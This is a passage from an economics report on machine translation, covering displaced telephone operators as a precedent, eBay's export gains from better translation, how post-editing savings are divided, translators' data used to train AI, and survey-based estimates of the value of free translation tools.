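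After a city switched, the number of operators aged 16 to 25 fell by 50 to 80 percent. Ten years later, women who had been operators before the change were less likely to be working, and those who worked tended to be in lower-paying occupations. Older operators were especially likely to have left the workforce. Feigenbaum and Gross also cite a 1933 report on 78 displaced operators. A year after losing their jobs, 18 were working for the telephone company again, 33 had found work in other industries, and 27 had apparently found none.

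Young women who reached working age after the change did much better. They were as likely to have a job as earlier generations, often as secretaries or in restaurants, and Feigenbaum and Gross found no sign that their wages were significantly lower. This suggests that people who never become translators lose less than people who have to stop translating.

The operators were young and had little training, and many would have left work within ten years anyway, whereas a translator of 50 has spent decades building her skills and may have another 15 years to work. On the other hand, automatic dialling replaced a city's operators almost at once, while some clients still want a human translator. The operators' employer could also offer some of them other jobs, but a freelance translator has no employer to do that.

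Small yearly losses for newcomers can add up over a long career. If a 22-year-old who would have earned $60,000 as a translator earns $57,000 in another job until she is 65, the present value of the difference is about $74,000, though she may prefer the other job.

Beginners' jobs are another concern, because many translators learned their trade on simple, cheap texts, which software handles best. The platform data didn't show that beginners were hit hardest, but they don't include agencies that used to train newcomers by having an experienced colleague revise their work. An agency that hires only experienced post-editors saves money now and leaves the training to someone else.

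Translation schools are closing too, though AI isn't always the main reason. Middlebury College gave financial reasons for ending in-person graduate programmes at its Middlebury Institute in Monterey. The institute's programmes in other subjects, such as nuclear non-proliferation and environmental policy, are closing as well. A small private school in an expensive part of California would have been vulnerable even if translation hadn't changed.

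AI could still have contributed by discouraging applicants. Students choose degrees based on the jobs they expect to find several years later, so applications can collapse while working translators still have plenty to do. Comparing applications for translation with those for the institute's other subjects, before and after 2022, would help separate the two causes. The closure matters even if AI had little to do with it, because employers will still need to replace translators and interpreters who leave, and a school that has dismissed its teachers can't quickly resume training if there is a shortage.

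## What cheaper translation does for trade and business

Surveys and official records show some of translators' losses. The gains of businesses that use translation are harder to measure, because a firm rarely knows which sales resulted from a clearer product description. The online marketplace eBay is an exception, because it replaced its translation software in 2014 and had records of its sales before and after.

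### Better translation on eBay

Shoppers in Spanish-speaking Latin America use eBay's American site. When someone types a search in Spanish, software translates it into English, looks for matching listings and shows their titles in Spanish. eBay used Bing Translator for this until 2014, when it switched to its own statistical system, in May for searches and in July for titles.

In *Does Machine Translation Affect International Trade?*, Brynjolfsson, Hui and Liu (2018) describe a test in which three linguists judged how Bing and the new system translated the 500 most frequent searches. A translation counted as correct if at least two of them accepted it. Bing got 84.4 percent right and the new system 91.4 percent. Bing had, for example, translated "ropa femenina" as "clothes female" instead of "women's clothing". Brynjolfsson and colleagues call the new system a moderate upgrade, but it cut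 the share of wrong translations nearly in half, from 15.6 to 8.6 percent.

They then used difference-in-differences to compare American exports to these countries with those to the other countries that eBay's sellers ship to. The two had moved in parallel during the year before the switch. In the six months after it, relative to the other countries, the number of items exported to Spanish-speaking Latin America rose by 17.5 percent and their dollar value by 13.1 percent. With a full year on each side of the switch, the increases were 20.9 and 17.0 percent. All four figures are again regression coefficients read directly as percentages, so the 17.5 percent increase is actually about 19 percent (e^0.175 = 1.191).

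Exports grew most for the goods and buyers where language should matter most. They rose 18.7 percent for varied goods such as clothing and antiques, compared with 12.5 percent for standard goods such as phones and books. Exports to inexperienced buyers rose 17.6 percent, compared with 11.5 percent for experienced buyers. An advertising campaign or a stronger peso would be unlikely to produce this pattern. eBay also didn't gain unusually many new buyers in the region.

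### Why the estimate fell to 10.9 percent

When Brynjolfsson and colleagues published the study in *Management Science* in 2019, the headline figure was 10.9 percent, mainly because they had changed the comparison. Comparing countries counts any other change in Latin American demand after May 2014 as an effect of translation. It also overstates the gap if sellers divert goods to Mexico that they would otherwise have sent to another country.

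The published version compares listings with long and short titles instead. A long title gives the software more to translate, so its listing should benefit more from a better system. According to MIT News' *When machine learning packs an economic punch*, trade rose by 1.06 percent for each additional word. Trade would therefore rise by about 5 percent for a listing with a five-word title and about 13 percent for one with a 12-word title. The overall increase of 10.9 percent is what this estimate implies for a title of a little over ten words, which is presumably the average length.

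The two estimates also cover different changes. The online appendix to *Does Machine Translation Affect International Trade?* still reports the 17.5 percent figure and says it combines the effects of translating searches and titles. The comparison by title length mainly measures the effect of translating titles, since better search translation probably helped listings with long and short titles about equally, so that most of its effect cancels out. The lower figure isn't simply a correction of the higher one, because some of the difference may be the benefit of better searches. Some may also be unrelated growth in Latin America, and the published results don't separate the two.

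The appendix also reports that after the launches in Europe, British exports to France, Italy and Spain rose by 13.9 percent. Exports from English-speaking countries to Russia rose by 17.1 percent, although Russia annexed Crimea soon after the launch there and sanctions followed.

Brynjolfsson told MIT News that the 10.9 percent increase in trade in these goods was equivalent to the effect of making the world 26 percent smaller, but he warned against generalising from it. eBay could replace one translation system with another without anyone having to change how they bought or sold. Most firms would first have to reorganise their work.

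### What extra exports are worth

A rise in exports is not an equal economic gain, because buyers pay for the goods and sellers have to obtain them. Suppose Latin American shoppers buy 1,000 items at $50 each. Better translation then spares them effort and doubt worth $4 per purchase, and sales rise by 175 items, or $8,750.

| Who gains | Calculation | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers, if they clear $10 an item after all costs | 175 × $10 | $1,750 |
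| Shoppers who buy only because of the better translation | ½ × 175 × $4 | $350 |
| Shoppers who would have bought anyway | 1,000 × $4 | $4,000 |

The total is $6,100, and most of it goes to people whose purchases don't add to exports. If the better translation were worth only $1 per purchase and sales still rose by 175, the total would be about $2,840. Nobody measured the value per purchase on eBay, so the same export figure could go with very different gains.

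Trade economists writing on VoxEU objected that the eBay exporters could have taken business from other American firms selling to Latin America, or from American exports to other regions. They compared this to a new bakery opening nearby, where people may switch to it without eating more bread. In that case, the sellers' $1,750 comes out of their rivals' profits. Similarly, if shoppers can now skip the importers who used to buy American goods and resell them locally with a Spanish description, the importers' lost margin has to be subtracted from the gain.

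Brynjolfsson and colleagues partly addressed this problem by repeating the comparison with all American exports to the same countries, and they estimated that eBay exports rose 11.8 to 13.3 percent. Diverted sales are less likely to have distorted this comparison group, since eBay handles only about 1.38 percent of American exports in the categories it sells. But we can't tell from it how many of the eBay sales were new. Even if all of them were, a 13 percent rise on eBay would increase American exports in those categories by only about 0.18 percent (0.0138 × 0.13), too little to notice in national statistics.

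The 2018 paper also concluded that buyers gained more than sellers. It reasoned that the average price must have fallen, because the number of items sold rose faster than their total value. This is weak evidence of price cuts, because sales of items under $10 rose by 19.3 percent and sales of items over $200 by 13.4 percent, and that shift could have lowered the average without any seller cutting a price.

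The VoxEU economists also estimated the most trade that translation could create. In their statistical models, two countries that share an official and a spoken language trade about e¹, or 2.7, times as much as similar countries that don't. They attribute 30 to 35 percent of this effect to the official language, which is the part that translation can imitate. That equals e^0.30 to e^0.35, or 35 to 42 percent more trade between the two countries, some of it diverted from others. The rest depends on talking directly, trusting each other and handling legal disputes abroad. Live speech translation has improved greatly since they wrote, so it may now make some of that direct conversation possible.

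Foreign trade can fall even when translation makes people better off. The same article gives the hypothetical example of software that removes the language barrier between Switzerland's German and French speakers. They would buy more from each other and perhaps less from Germany and France, so foreign trade could shrink relative to domestic trade even though Swiss shoppers would have more choice.

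### Newer estimates for firms, books and research

The largest recent figure comes from the European Commission's *EU language technologies could boost intra-EU trade by up to €360 billion* (2025). Machine translation accounts for up to €300 billion of that, all of it among small and medium-sized firms that already trade abroad. According to the study behind the figure, seven in ten people always choose their native language over English when browsing. But a shopper who prefers a Polish page to an English one won't necessarily buy more, and the €300 billion is an upper limit. If sellers kept a fifth of the price as profit, as in the eBay example, they would gain up to €60 billion, before subtracting what rival sellers lose. The Commission also had a project to promote, a scheme for pooling European language data that had started two months earlier.

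Surveys of companies give some idea of how many use AI translation, but little idea of what they gain from it. The World Trade Organization reported in 2025 that nearly 90 percent of firms using AI saw tangible benefits in their trading activities. Those benefits could come from quicker customs paperwork or better market research as well as translation, and the sample excludes firms that tried AI and gave it up. In a survey of 5,005 business leaders by the translation-software company DeepL, 68 percent said they still relied on manual processes and traditional tools to manage translation. DeepL sells an alternative to those methods, and the category is vague. But if the figure is even roughly right, most of the savings for many firms, and most of the losses for the translators who work for them, are still to come.

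There is less evidence on services than on goods. According to Machine Translate's *The machine translation newsletter* (2026), the discussion site Reddit credited machine translation with record growth in its international users. This is the company's own explanation, and Reddit makes its money from advertising. Services such as consulting and legal advice depend more on conversation, so they face more of the language barrier that written translation can't remove.

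AI translation can make new books available or replace translators on books that would have been published anyway. Publishers Weekly reports that the academic publisher Taylor & Francis announced in March 2025 that it would use AI to produce English translations of books with too small an audience to justify a human translator. In January 2026, Harlequin France switched to AI and post-editors, replacing many translators who were already working on its novels. Taylor & Francis's readers get books they would not have had, and translators lose little. Harlequin's readers get much the same novels as before, so most of the publisher's saving is income that translators used to earn.

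Cheaper translation could also help authors who don't write in English. Across most of Europe, 50 to 70 percent of translated titles come from English, according to a report covered by Publishers Weekly. AI might lower that share by making more Slovenian novels affordable to translate, or raise it by making more American ones affordable. More titles may not add much value for readers. Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*, found that books containing AI-written text made up more than half of new releases in 2025 but raised consumer surplus only modestly, because people read them less. Translated books differ in that someone thought the original worth publishing.

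For researchers, the benefit is mostly access. *Science Across Languages* (2025), which tests language models on translating scientific papers, cites a survey in which 96 percent of respondents agreed that the dominance of English in academia gives native speakers a disproportionate advantage. The survey measured opinion, so it can't be used to estimate how many papers go unread or how many grants are lost. The gain to a chemist who reads a paper in translation would not appear in trade data, because she buys nothing.

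### Who keeps the saving

Two surveys described earlier allow a rough estimate of how agencies and their clients divide the saving from post-editing. Belgian agencies paid freelancers an average of €0.10 a word for translation and €0.06 for post-editing, and European agencies reported a stable gross margin of 38 percent. The table shows how the money would be divided, in cents per word, if those figures applied to the same job.

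| | Translation | Post-editing, saving passed on | Post-editing, client's price unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client pays | 16.1 | 9.7 | 16.1 |
| Translator receives | 10.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Agency keeps | 6.1 | 3.7 | 10.1 |

If agencies had kept the whole saving, their margin on post-editing would have been about 63 percent. Their overall margin stayed stable, so most of the saving probably went to clients. In the middle column, the client saves 6.4 cents a word, 4 cents from the translator's fee and 2.4 from the agency.

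The calculation combines Belgian rates with margins from across Europe. Those margins cover all of an agency's translation work, so agencies could be earning higher margins on post-editing and lower margins on other translation work.

Revenue figures don't settle the matter either. In the same European survey, half of the agencies reported lower revenue, by 19 percent on average, and 18 percent reported higher revenue, by 16 percent. If revenue at the remaining agencies didn't change, the average change was

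0.50 × (−19) + 0.18 × 16 = −6.6 percent,

with a one-person agency counting as much as a large one. The survey gives no percentage for freelancers' rates, so nobody can tell whether they fell by more or less than 6.6 percent. Tracing the saving properly would require the client's price, the translator's fee, the software bill and the hours worked for the same set of jobs, before and after the agency adopted the software. No public dataset seems to contain all four.

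The software bill is the least visible of these. Machine Translate's newsletter reported in May 2026 that TransPerfect, one of the largest agencies, had taken over the translation-technology company Unbabel, and that its competitor RWS had outsourced its AI to the model developer Cohere. When an agency rents its AI, part of what the table counts as the agency's share goes to the developer. Competition from free services probably keeps those payments low for ordinary text, but the contracts are private.

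Even less is known about the clients' own customers. Suppose the company that saves $80,000 a year on its original million words of translation sells $100 million of kitchen appliances. If it passes on the whole saving, its prices fall by 0.08 percent, or 40 cents on a $500 oven. That is too small to show up in a price index, although customers as a group would receive the full $80,000.

### Translators' work as training data

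Some of the value that clients and technology firms now receive comes from translators' earlier work. A translation memory is a database that pairs each sentence of a text with its translation. Translators use it to keep their terminology consistent, and agencies use it to pay less for repeated sentences. It is also well suited to training translation software, because each pair contains a sentence and a correct translation of it. Yamada (2026) argues in *Translators as Invisible Teachers of AI* that translators have been training their own replacements for decades without recognition or pay.

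Yamada traces several ways translators' work reaches AI developers. Most agency contracts give the translation memory to the agency or its client, and some large agencies train their own systems on it or sell the data. Developers also collect translations from the web, such as government documents, film subtitles and volunteers' work, without a contract with the people who wrote them. Post-editing adds a continuous supply of machine errors paired with human corrections. eBay's system also benefited from language experts' corrections to its output.

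Translators' work contributed more to some AI systems than to others. The statistical and neural translation systems of the 2000s and 2010s could not have worked without translated text. The transformer, the network design behind ChatGPT, also began as a translation system, tested on English–German and English–French. But large language models learn mainly from ordinary text in one language at a time, and Yamada accepts that translation data alone did not produce them.

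Copyright gives translators a weak claim. The Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, treats a translation as a derivative work, so the translator can hold rights in her wording but is still subject to the original author's rights. Moorkens and colleagues observe that translation data tends to end up with large organisations through contract or precedent. A translator who has signed away her rights usually can't sue, whatever the law says about training. Copyright also doesn't protect her judgement, such as how she resolves an ambiguity or chooses between two legal terms. Yamada argues that this judgement is what AI systems extract.

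The law on training AI varies by country. Japan generally allows developers to analyse works for purposes other than enjoyment, unless this unreasonably harms the copyright holder, and authors cannot opt out. The European Union lets rights holders opt their works out of commercial data mining and requires developers of general-purpose AI to publish a summary of their training content. In the United States, courts decide case by case whether training is "fair use", a legal exception for certain unlicensed uses. In June 2025 two judges in California ruled that training language models on books was fair use, though one held that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. A Delaware court ruled against the maker of a legal research tool trained on a competing database's editorial summaries, and an appeals court upheld that decision in September 2026. None of these cases involved translation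 memories.

Yamada argues that the fee covered the translation, but the contract quietly added reuse rights that nobody had priced. Yamada is answering the objection that clients have already paid for the work, just as a restaurant that buys a table owes the carpenter no share of its earnings. The argument is most convincing for contracts signed before anyone expected the text to train a competitor. A post-editor who signs today knows what may happen to her corrections, although she may have little power to refuse. The objection doesn't apply to volunteers whose subtitles developers copied from the web, since they never sold anything.

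Another objection is that nobody can price one person's contribution. Suppose a developer trains a system on 10 billion translated words, 5 million of them by one translator. Without her text the system would work just as well, so her individual contribution is worth almost nothing. Without anyone's text there would be no system. Songwriters face a similar problem, and collecting societies deal with it by gathering licence fees and dividing them by an agreed rule. If developers paid $10 million a year for the 10 billion words, she would receive

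$10,000,000 × (5,000,000 ÷ 10,000,000,000) = $5,000 a year.

The division is easy, but the $10 million is invented, and a real figure would have to come from bargaining or legislation. Yamada proposes collective bodies of this kind and sees some leverage for translators, because models trained repeatedly on machine-written text get worse and good human translations are becoming scarcer. But Yamada also cites research showing that fairly small amounts of translated text can improve a language model, which would let developers buy from a few translators and ignore the rest.

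Such payments would also go to different people from those who have lost most. A retired translator with 30 years of text in the database would receive a large share, while someone who entered the profession in 2021 and lost her clients in 2023 would receive very little.

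## How free translation is valued when nobody pays for it

Companies that buy translation have invoices, and eBay had sales records, but there is no record of what a tourist gains by pointing her phone at a menu. Most users of machine translation are like her, so economists have to estimate their gains indirectly.

### Why free translation barely registers in GDP

Gross domestic product (GDP) adds up the market value of the final goods and services a country produces, so a free service adds nothing, however many people use it. When a free service replaces a paid one, measured output can fall. Brynjolfsson, Eggers and Gannamaneni (2018), in *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-being*, give the example of Encyclopaedia Britannica, which stopped printing in 2012. Its sales had counted towards GDP, while Wikipedia, which has over 60 times as many articles, contributes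 almost nothing.

Suppose a family used to spend $60 on having letters translated and now uses a free app. If the family spends the $60 on a restaurant meal instead, total spending stays the same. GDP doesn't reflect that the family now has the meal as well as the translated letters.

Direct sales of machine translation, not counting general AI subscriptions, came to an estimated $1.4 billion in 2025, according to a BBC figure that Colliander (2026) repeats in *AI översätter en biljon ord i månaden*. Google also earns advertising revenue from people who use its free services, but statisticians treat advertising as an input to the products it promotes, not as a final product.

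Advertising revenue is a poor measure of users' gains because advertisers pay for the number of views, regardless of how much each viewer benefits. Google earned about $36 billion from advertising in 2011, while its chief economist, Hal Varian, estimated that its users gained between $65 billion and $150 billion.

### A trillion words at ten cents each

The simplest way to value a free service is by its replacement cost, which is what the paid version would cost. By Yao's count, people translate about a trillion words a month with Google's tools, including Search and the camera features as well as Translate. At $0.10 a word, human translators would charge

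12 × 1,000,000,000,000 × $0.10 = $1.2 trillion a year,

more than 850 times the direct sales of machine translation. At the 350 words an hour that Belgian agency rates imply, the job would also take about 17 million full-time translators, more than 200 times as many as work in the United States.

The average user translates about 1,000 words a month, for which a human would charge $100. Valuing free translation at that rate gives a total that is far too high, because users would have bought hardly any of those words at that price. For example, a tourist who points her camera at a menu gets a translation of every dish, including the ones she would never order.

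Replacement cost measures a real saving only for words that somebody would otherwise have paid a translator to translate. Suppose people would have paid for 1 percent of the words, and the rest are worth a tenth of a cent each to the people who read them. The saving on the 1 percent is $12 billion a year, much of it income that translators lose. The other 99 percent are worth about $12 billion, which brings the total to $24 billion, a fiftieth of the $1.2 trillion replacement cost. Both assumptions are invented, but the true value is probably much closer to the lower figure.

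Ten cents a word can also be far too low. A patient in a foreign hospital would pay much more than that to tell a doctor about her penicillin allergy.

### Valuing the time people spend

In time-based valuation, economists use the time people spend on a free service, in place of a price, to estimate how much they value it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues summarise two such studies. Goolsbee and Klenow put the value of the internet to the median American at about $3,000 a year in 2005. Brynjolfsson and Oh took into account that people without the internet could watch television instead, and estimated that American users' gains from the internet grew by about $25 billion a year between 2007 and 2011.

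The results depend heavily on what an hour is worth. *GDP-B* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2023), a proposal for adding free goods to national accounts, includes a rough check using Facebook. The average American user spent about 240 hours a year on the site, so at $20 an hour, the time of 202 million users was worth almost $970 billion. When the researchers offered people money to stop using Facebook, the answers implied a value of $102 billion, so an hour on the site is evidently worth less than an hour's pay to most people.

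Time spent is an even worse guide to the value of translation, because a good translation tool saves time. Reading 1,000 words takes about five minutes, which is worth $1.67 at $20 an hour. At 1,000 words a month, that comes to $20 a year per user, or $20 billion for Google's billion users, many of whom earn far less than $20 an hour. If the app became twice as quick to use, people would spend less time on it and the estimated benefit would fall.

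### Offering people money to give something up

Economists can also ask users directly, using a choice experiment. Most people find it hard to name a price for something they have never bought, so researchers offer each person a single random sum to give up the service for a while, and the person says yes or no. The experiment measures willingness to accept, the smallest payment for which someone would give up something they already have.

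One answer reveals little about one person, but thousands of answers show how the share who accept rises with the offer. Researchers usually fit a logit curve, an S-shaped curve that stays between 0 and 100 percent:

share who accept $p = 1 / (1 + e^−(α + β ln p)).

Here α sets how willing people are in general, and β how strongly a higher offer sways them. Half of the users accept when α + β ln p = 0, so the median willingness to accept is

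median = e^(−α/β).

The mean takes more work. Someone who needs $30 refuses every offer between $0 and $30, so adding up the refusals at every possible price gives the total that everyone needs. The mean is therefore the area under the curve of refusals:

mean = ∫ (share who refuse $p) dp, from $0 up to the highest offer.

The mean and the median can be very different. If three people need $2, $10 and $300 in compensation, the median is $10 and the mean is $104. The median better describes a typical user, but multiplying it by three gives only $30, while compensating all three would cost $312, which is three times the mean.

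In 2016 and 2017, Brynjolfsson and colleagues offered 2,885 American Facebook users sums from $1 to $1,000 to give up the site for a month. They told the users that one in every 200 would have their choice carried out, and checked online that those selected stayed away. The median value users put on a month of Facebook was $48.49 in 2016 and $37.76 in 2017. The fall may be due to chance, because the margins of error overlapped widely.

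Larger surveys without real payments covered eight types of online service, but not translation. In 2017 the median American would have needed $17,530 to give up search engines for a year, $8,414 for email, $3,648 for maps and $155 for messaging apps.

### Adding free goods to GDP

*GDP-B* turns such answers into a growth rate. The simpler of its two methods adds the income that people would need in place of the free service to ordinary GDP:

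total income = GDP + (median willingness to accept × number of users).

Brynjolfsson and colleagues combined the two years of Facebook data and got a median of $42.17 a month, or $506 a year. Multiplying by 202 million users gives the $102 billion. Adding that to American GDP for 2017 raises it from $19.39 trillion to $19.49 trillion. Facebook didn't exist in 2003, so it adds nothing to that year. With Facebook included, growth after inflation between 2003 and 2017 was 29.5 percent instead of 28.8 percent, or about 0.05 percentage points more a year.

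The other method also requires guessing the price at which nobody would have wanted Facebook, and the result changes a lot with that guess. A line through the answers to all but the lowest and highest offers gives a price of $2,152 a year, which means Facebook adds about 0.11 percentage points to annual growth. Including those two offers raises the price to $8,126 and the addition to nearly 0.4 points. An earlier draft, *The Digital Economy, GDP and Consumer Welfare* (2018), put the addition at nearly 0.5 points.

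Applying this to translation would be harder. Google has offered free translation since 2001, when it covered eight languages to and from English. By 2016 the service covered 103 languages and had hundreds of millions of users (Google, 2016). The service's contribution to growth in a given year is the increase in its value over the year before, and nobody measured its value in either year.

### The $172 billion estimate for chatbots

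The most relevant figures come from *What is Generative AI Worth?* by Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026). They recruited American users of AI chatbots through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys, and used the answers of 1,491 people from July 2025 and 1,908 from March 2026. They offered each person $1, $10, $20, $50, $100, $200 or $500 to give up all tools like ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot for a month.

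| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean willingness to accept, per month | $98.00 | $124.50 |
| Median willingness to accept, per month | $3.39 | $11.48 |
| American users | 98.8 million | 115.3 million |
| Total per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

The total is the mean multiplied by the number of users aged 18 to 64 and by 12 months, so it leaves out older users. By comparison, Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite an estimate that chatbots earned $14.2 billion from consumers worldwide in 2025.

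The paper gives the 2025 median as $3.39 in the results table but $2.27 in the text. The rise to $11.40 is roughly fivefold from the lower figure, as stated in the text, but only a little over threefold from $3.39. The discrepancy doesn't affect the $172 billion, which depends on the mean, but it leaves unclear how fast the typical user's valuation grew.

### Half the value from a few dozen answers

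Twelve percent of people refused even $500. The calculation gives each of them a value of exactly $500, so they contribute

0.12 × $500 = $60

to the mean of $124.50, or about half. If the seven offers went to equal numbers of people, about 270 people saw the $500 offer and about 33 refused it. Roughly half of the $172 billion therefore rests on 33 answers. With a group that small, the true share could easily be 8 or 16 percent, and their contribution $40 or $80.

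The fitted curve depends even more on these people. The published mean and median together imply that α is about −1.00 and β about 0.41. With those values, the curve predicts that 17 percent would refuse $500, but only 12 percent did, so the mean may be somewhat too high for that reason alone.

A β below 1 has a worse consequence. The share who refuse then shrinks so slowly as the offer rises that the mean, which is the area under the curve, would be infinite without a cap on the offer. Raising the cap adds a large amount to the mean. The table uses the same curve with different caps.

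| Highest amount counted | Mean per month | Total per year |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | $38.50 | $53 billion |
| $200 | $65 | $89 billion |
| $500 (the published estimate) | $124.50 | $172 billion |
| $1,000 (the top offer for Facebook) | $201 | $279 billion |

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call the $500 cap conservative because some people would need more than that to give up AI. This is true if refusals are honest valuations, but people may also refuse because they don't believe the offer, click without reading or need the tool to keep their jobs. Nearly half of the sample used AI for work, and GDP already includes some of the value of that use through what their employers sell.

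Careless answers raise the mean much more than the median. In the Facebook study, Brynjolfsson and colleagues replaced 800 of about 1,500 answers with random ones. The median fell from about $48 to $46, while the mean rose from about $350 to $431, so they decided to report only medians. *GDP-B* also uses the median.

Multiplying the median chatbot user's $11.48 by the same number of users gives $16 billion a year instead of $172 billion. That total is too low because it ignores how much the users who value chatbots most would lose. The true total is probably between the two, but it could be higher if many of the refusals were honest.

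### What people would really accept

Nobody in the chatbot survey had to give anything up. In the Facebook study, a separate group answered the same question with no real money at stake, and their median was $13.80 in 2016 and $9.18 in 2017. People who might have to leave Facebook needed 3.5 to 4.1 times as much. If the same ratio held for chatbots, their median would be $40 or more. But that ratio comes from a social network that people had used for years, and we can't tell whether it applies to a tool that many had only recently started using.

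People usually demand more to give up something they have than they would pay to get it, partly because their income limits what they can pay but not what they can demand. A student with $50 to spare can't pay more than $50 for a month of translation, but she can turn down $200 to go without it.

The gap can be very large. In another experiment, Brynjolfsson and colleagues had 503 people rank the loss of various services against earning less money, which is closer to asking what they would pay. By these rankings, losing the entire internet for a year was equivalent to earning about $9,700 less. The median person in the other surveys needed $17,530 to give up search engines alone.

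Consumer surplus is normally based on what users would pay for a service, so using the term for a total based on willingness to accept, the payment they would require to give it up, makes the gains look larger. The choice between the two measures depends on whether people are entitled to the service they already have, a question that can't be answered with surveys.

Close substitutes matter most for translation. Imagine a traveller with two equally good free translation apps. She would give up either for $1, because she could use the other, but she might need $40 to give up both. Adding the separate answers gives $2, a twentieth of what translation is worth to her. In the Facebook study, people who also used Instagram or YouTube were likewise more willing to give up Facebook. In the chatbot survey, someone who gave up ChatGPT for a month could still use Google Translate, so the answers probably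 include little of the value of basic translation.

The value also depends on how long people are asked to go without the service. Many people need translation only occasionally, so someone who wouldn't miss it in March might pay a lot for it during a trip in August. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that people might want more than 12 times as much money to give up chatbots for a year as for a month, since they can put off some tasks for a few weeks. But *GDP-B* mentions hypothetical experiments in which people wanted only about ten times as much to give up Facebook for a year as for a month.

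### How much of the value belongs to translation

No published study seems to have asked people what they would need in return for giving up machine translation. The chatbot survey comes close, but it groups translation with writing, editing and summarising. In the March 2026 sample, 54 percent used AI for at least one of these tasks, and they didn't value chatbots significantly more than the rest did, after allowing for other differences between users.

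The value of free translation can also be estimated from its share of chatbot use. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) sorted a large sample of messages by topic and found that 4.5 percent were for translation. Applying this share to the $172 billion gives about $7.8 billion a year, or $5.60 a month per user.

That share may be out of date. Translation was about a sixth of the writing category, and UNU's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* reports that writing fell from 36 to 24 percent of messages. If translation stayed at a sixth of writing, it made up just under 4 percent of messages by the end of that period. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) runs to September 2026 but divides messages only into broad topics, so it can't show how translation's share has changed since then.

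A bigger problem is that the share of messages may be very different from the share of value. A person might send 20 messages planning a holiday and one asking what a letter from the immigration office means, and the question about the letter might matter most. The 4.5 percent also comes from users around the world, while the $172 billion covers only the United States, and Americans who speak only English probably translate less than the average user.

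Chatbot messages also leave out Google Translate and similar tools. Translate has a billion users, and about 80 million of them are American if the American share is 8 percent, roughly what it was for Translate's traffic in 2012. The survey's lowest offer for giving up chatbots was $1 a month, and the median user needed $11.48. Applying those two amounts to Translate, with no better evidence available, gives a rough range of $80 million to $920 million a month for American users.

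| | Low estimate per year | High estimate per year |
|---|---|---|
| Translation by chatbots | $0.6 billion (3.8 percent of $16 billion) | $7.8 billion (4.5 percent of $172 billion) |
| Google Translate and similar tools | $1 billion (80 million users at $1 a month) | $11 billion (80 million users at $11.48 a month) |
| Total | about $2 billion | about $19 billion |

This range shows what follows from the assumptions, and the true value could easily lie outside it. Each 1 percent of the 80 million who would refuse $500 a month would add

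800,000 × $500 × 12 = $4.8 billion a year,

so a small group who badly need translation could double the high estimate. The two rows also value each type of tool on the assumption that the other remains available. Losing both at once would cost users more than the sum, as it would the traveller with two apps.

The table also doesn't show what language models have added since 2022. Most people who now ask ChatGPT for a translation could have used a free tool before, so their gain is the difference in quality and convenience. It might be small for a restaurant menu and large for a letter that needs the right tone.

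Outside the United States, the value is probably larger in total but smaller per person in dollars. If each of Google's billion users gained $1 a month, the total would be $12 billion a year. A higher estimate would need evidence on what translation is worth to people in countries such as India or Brazil, and the surveys above covered only Americans.

### Who values the tools most, and who is missing

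In the chatbot survey, regular users needed about $37 a month more than infrequent ones. Men needed about $9 more than women, and people who used AI at work about $9 more than those who didn't. Asian Americans needed about $19 more than white Americans. Translation could be one reason, since many Asian Americans have relatives who speak another language, but Hispanic respondents didn't differ significantly from white ones, which counts against this. The survey didn't record what languages people speak or where they were born, so its data can't show whether translation explains the difference.

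The people who probably need free translation most are the least likely to answer a survey like this one, because the published questionnaire is in English and participants have to find a website and sign up. A recent migrant who uses her phone to read a landlord's letter or a child's school report would struggle to do this. If 10 million people like her each needed $100 a month to give up free translation, they would add $12 billion a year to its estimated value, about as much as the high estimate for all 80 million American users of Google Translate and similar tools.

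Migrants may use these tools a lot. WiFi HiFi lists English with Chinese, Arabic, Farsi and Russian among the ten most popular language pairs on Google Translate in Canada. But students of those languages translate them too, and according to the same report, one in three users goes beyond translation to learn a language.

Evidence from other countries suggests that poorer users gain more relative to their income. NBER's *Estimating Consumer Welfare Gains from Free Online Services* (2023) describes a choice experiment with 39,717 Facebook users in 13 countries, some of whom had their choices carried out. The researchers valued ten free services, including Google Search and WhatsApp but no translation tool, at $2.52 trillion a year, or about 6 percent of the countries' combined GDP. The value was higher relative to income in poorer countries and among people with lower incomes. Several of the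 researchers worked for Meta, Facebook's owner, which benefits from evidence that its free services are valuable. The sample excluded people who don't use Facebook.

Speakers of small languages may gain in a way that translation data don't capture. In June 2026, according to Search Engine Journal, Uzbek, Kazakh and Burmese had the fastest growth in active ChatGPT users among languages with over a million users. Someone who asks a medical question in Burmese may get an answer that the model learned mostly from English text. She gets information that was mostly written in another language, but OpenAI would count her message as a request for information, not as translation.

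A direct study would have to recruit people in the languages they speak and offer them money to give up every translation tool at once. It would be hard to enforce that choice. The Facebook researchers could see whether someone had logged in, but translation is built into search engines, browsers, cameras and chatbots, so it would be difficult to check that a participant had gone a month without it.

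## What wrong translations cost and who bears it

Choice experiments infer the benefit of a service from how much compensation people would need to give it up. This works only if people know roughly how good the service is, and someone who can't read the original usually doesn't know how good the translation is. If a translated letter gives her deadline as the 12th instead of the 2nd, she will be as satisfied as someone with a correct translation, at least until the real deadline has passed.

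Suppose a correct translation of an official letter is worth $5 to her, a wrong one costs her $50 in fees and lost time, and 4 percent are wrong. The tool is then worth

0.96 × $5 − 0.04 × $50 = $2.80

per letter. If she believes it is always right, her willingness to accept is $5, and that is what a survey would record. At an error rate of 10 percent, the tool would cost her 50 cents a letter on average, but the survey would still record $5. For menus and holiday chat, where errors cost almost nothing, the survey figures hold up much better.

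The method also fails when somebody else picks the tool. A patient who gets a machine-translated sheet from a hospital didn't choose machine translation and may not know the hospital used it.

### Why readers miss errors

In *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested 452 visitors to a language museum in Washington. The visitors helped a fictional Spanish speaker find something she had lost in the building. They saw four of her messages with English translations, two of them faulty, and chose which of two pictures matched each message. In one message she wrote that she had stepped on letters from many languages, meaning a decorated floor, but the translation included "Write letters", which pointed to a wall of sticky notes.

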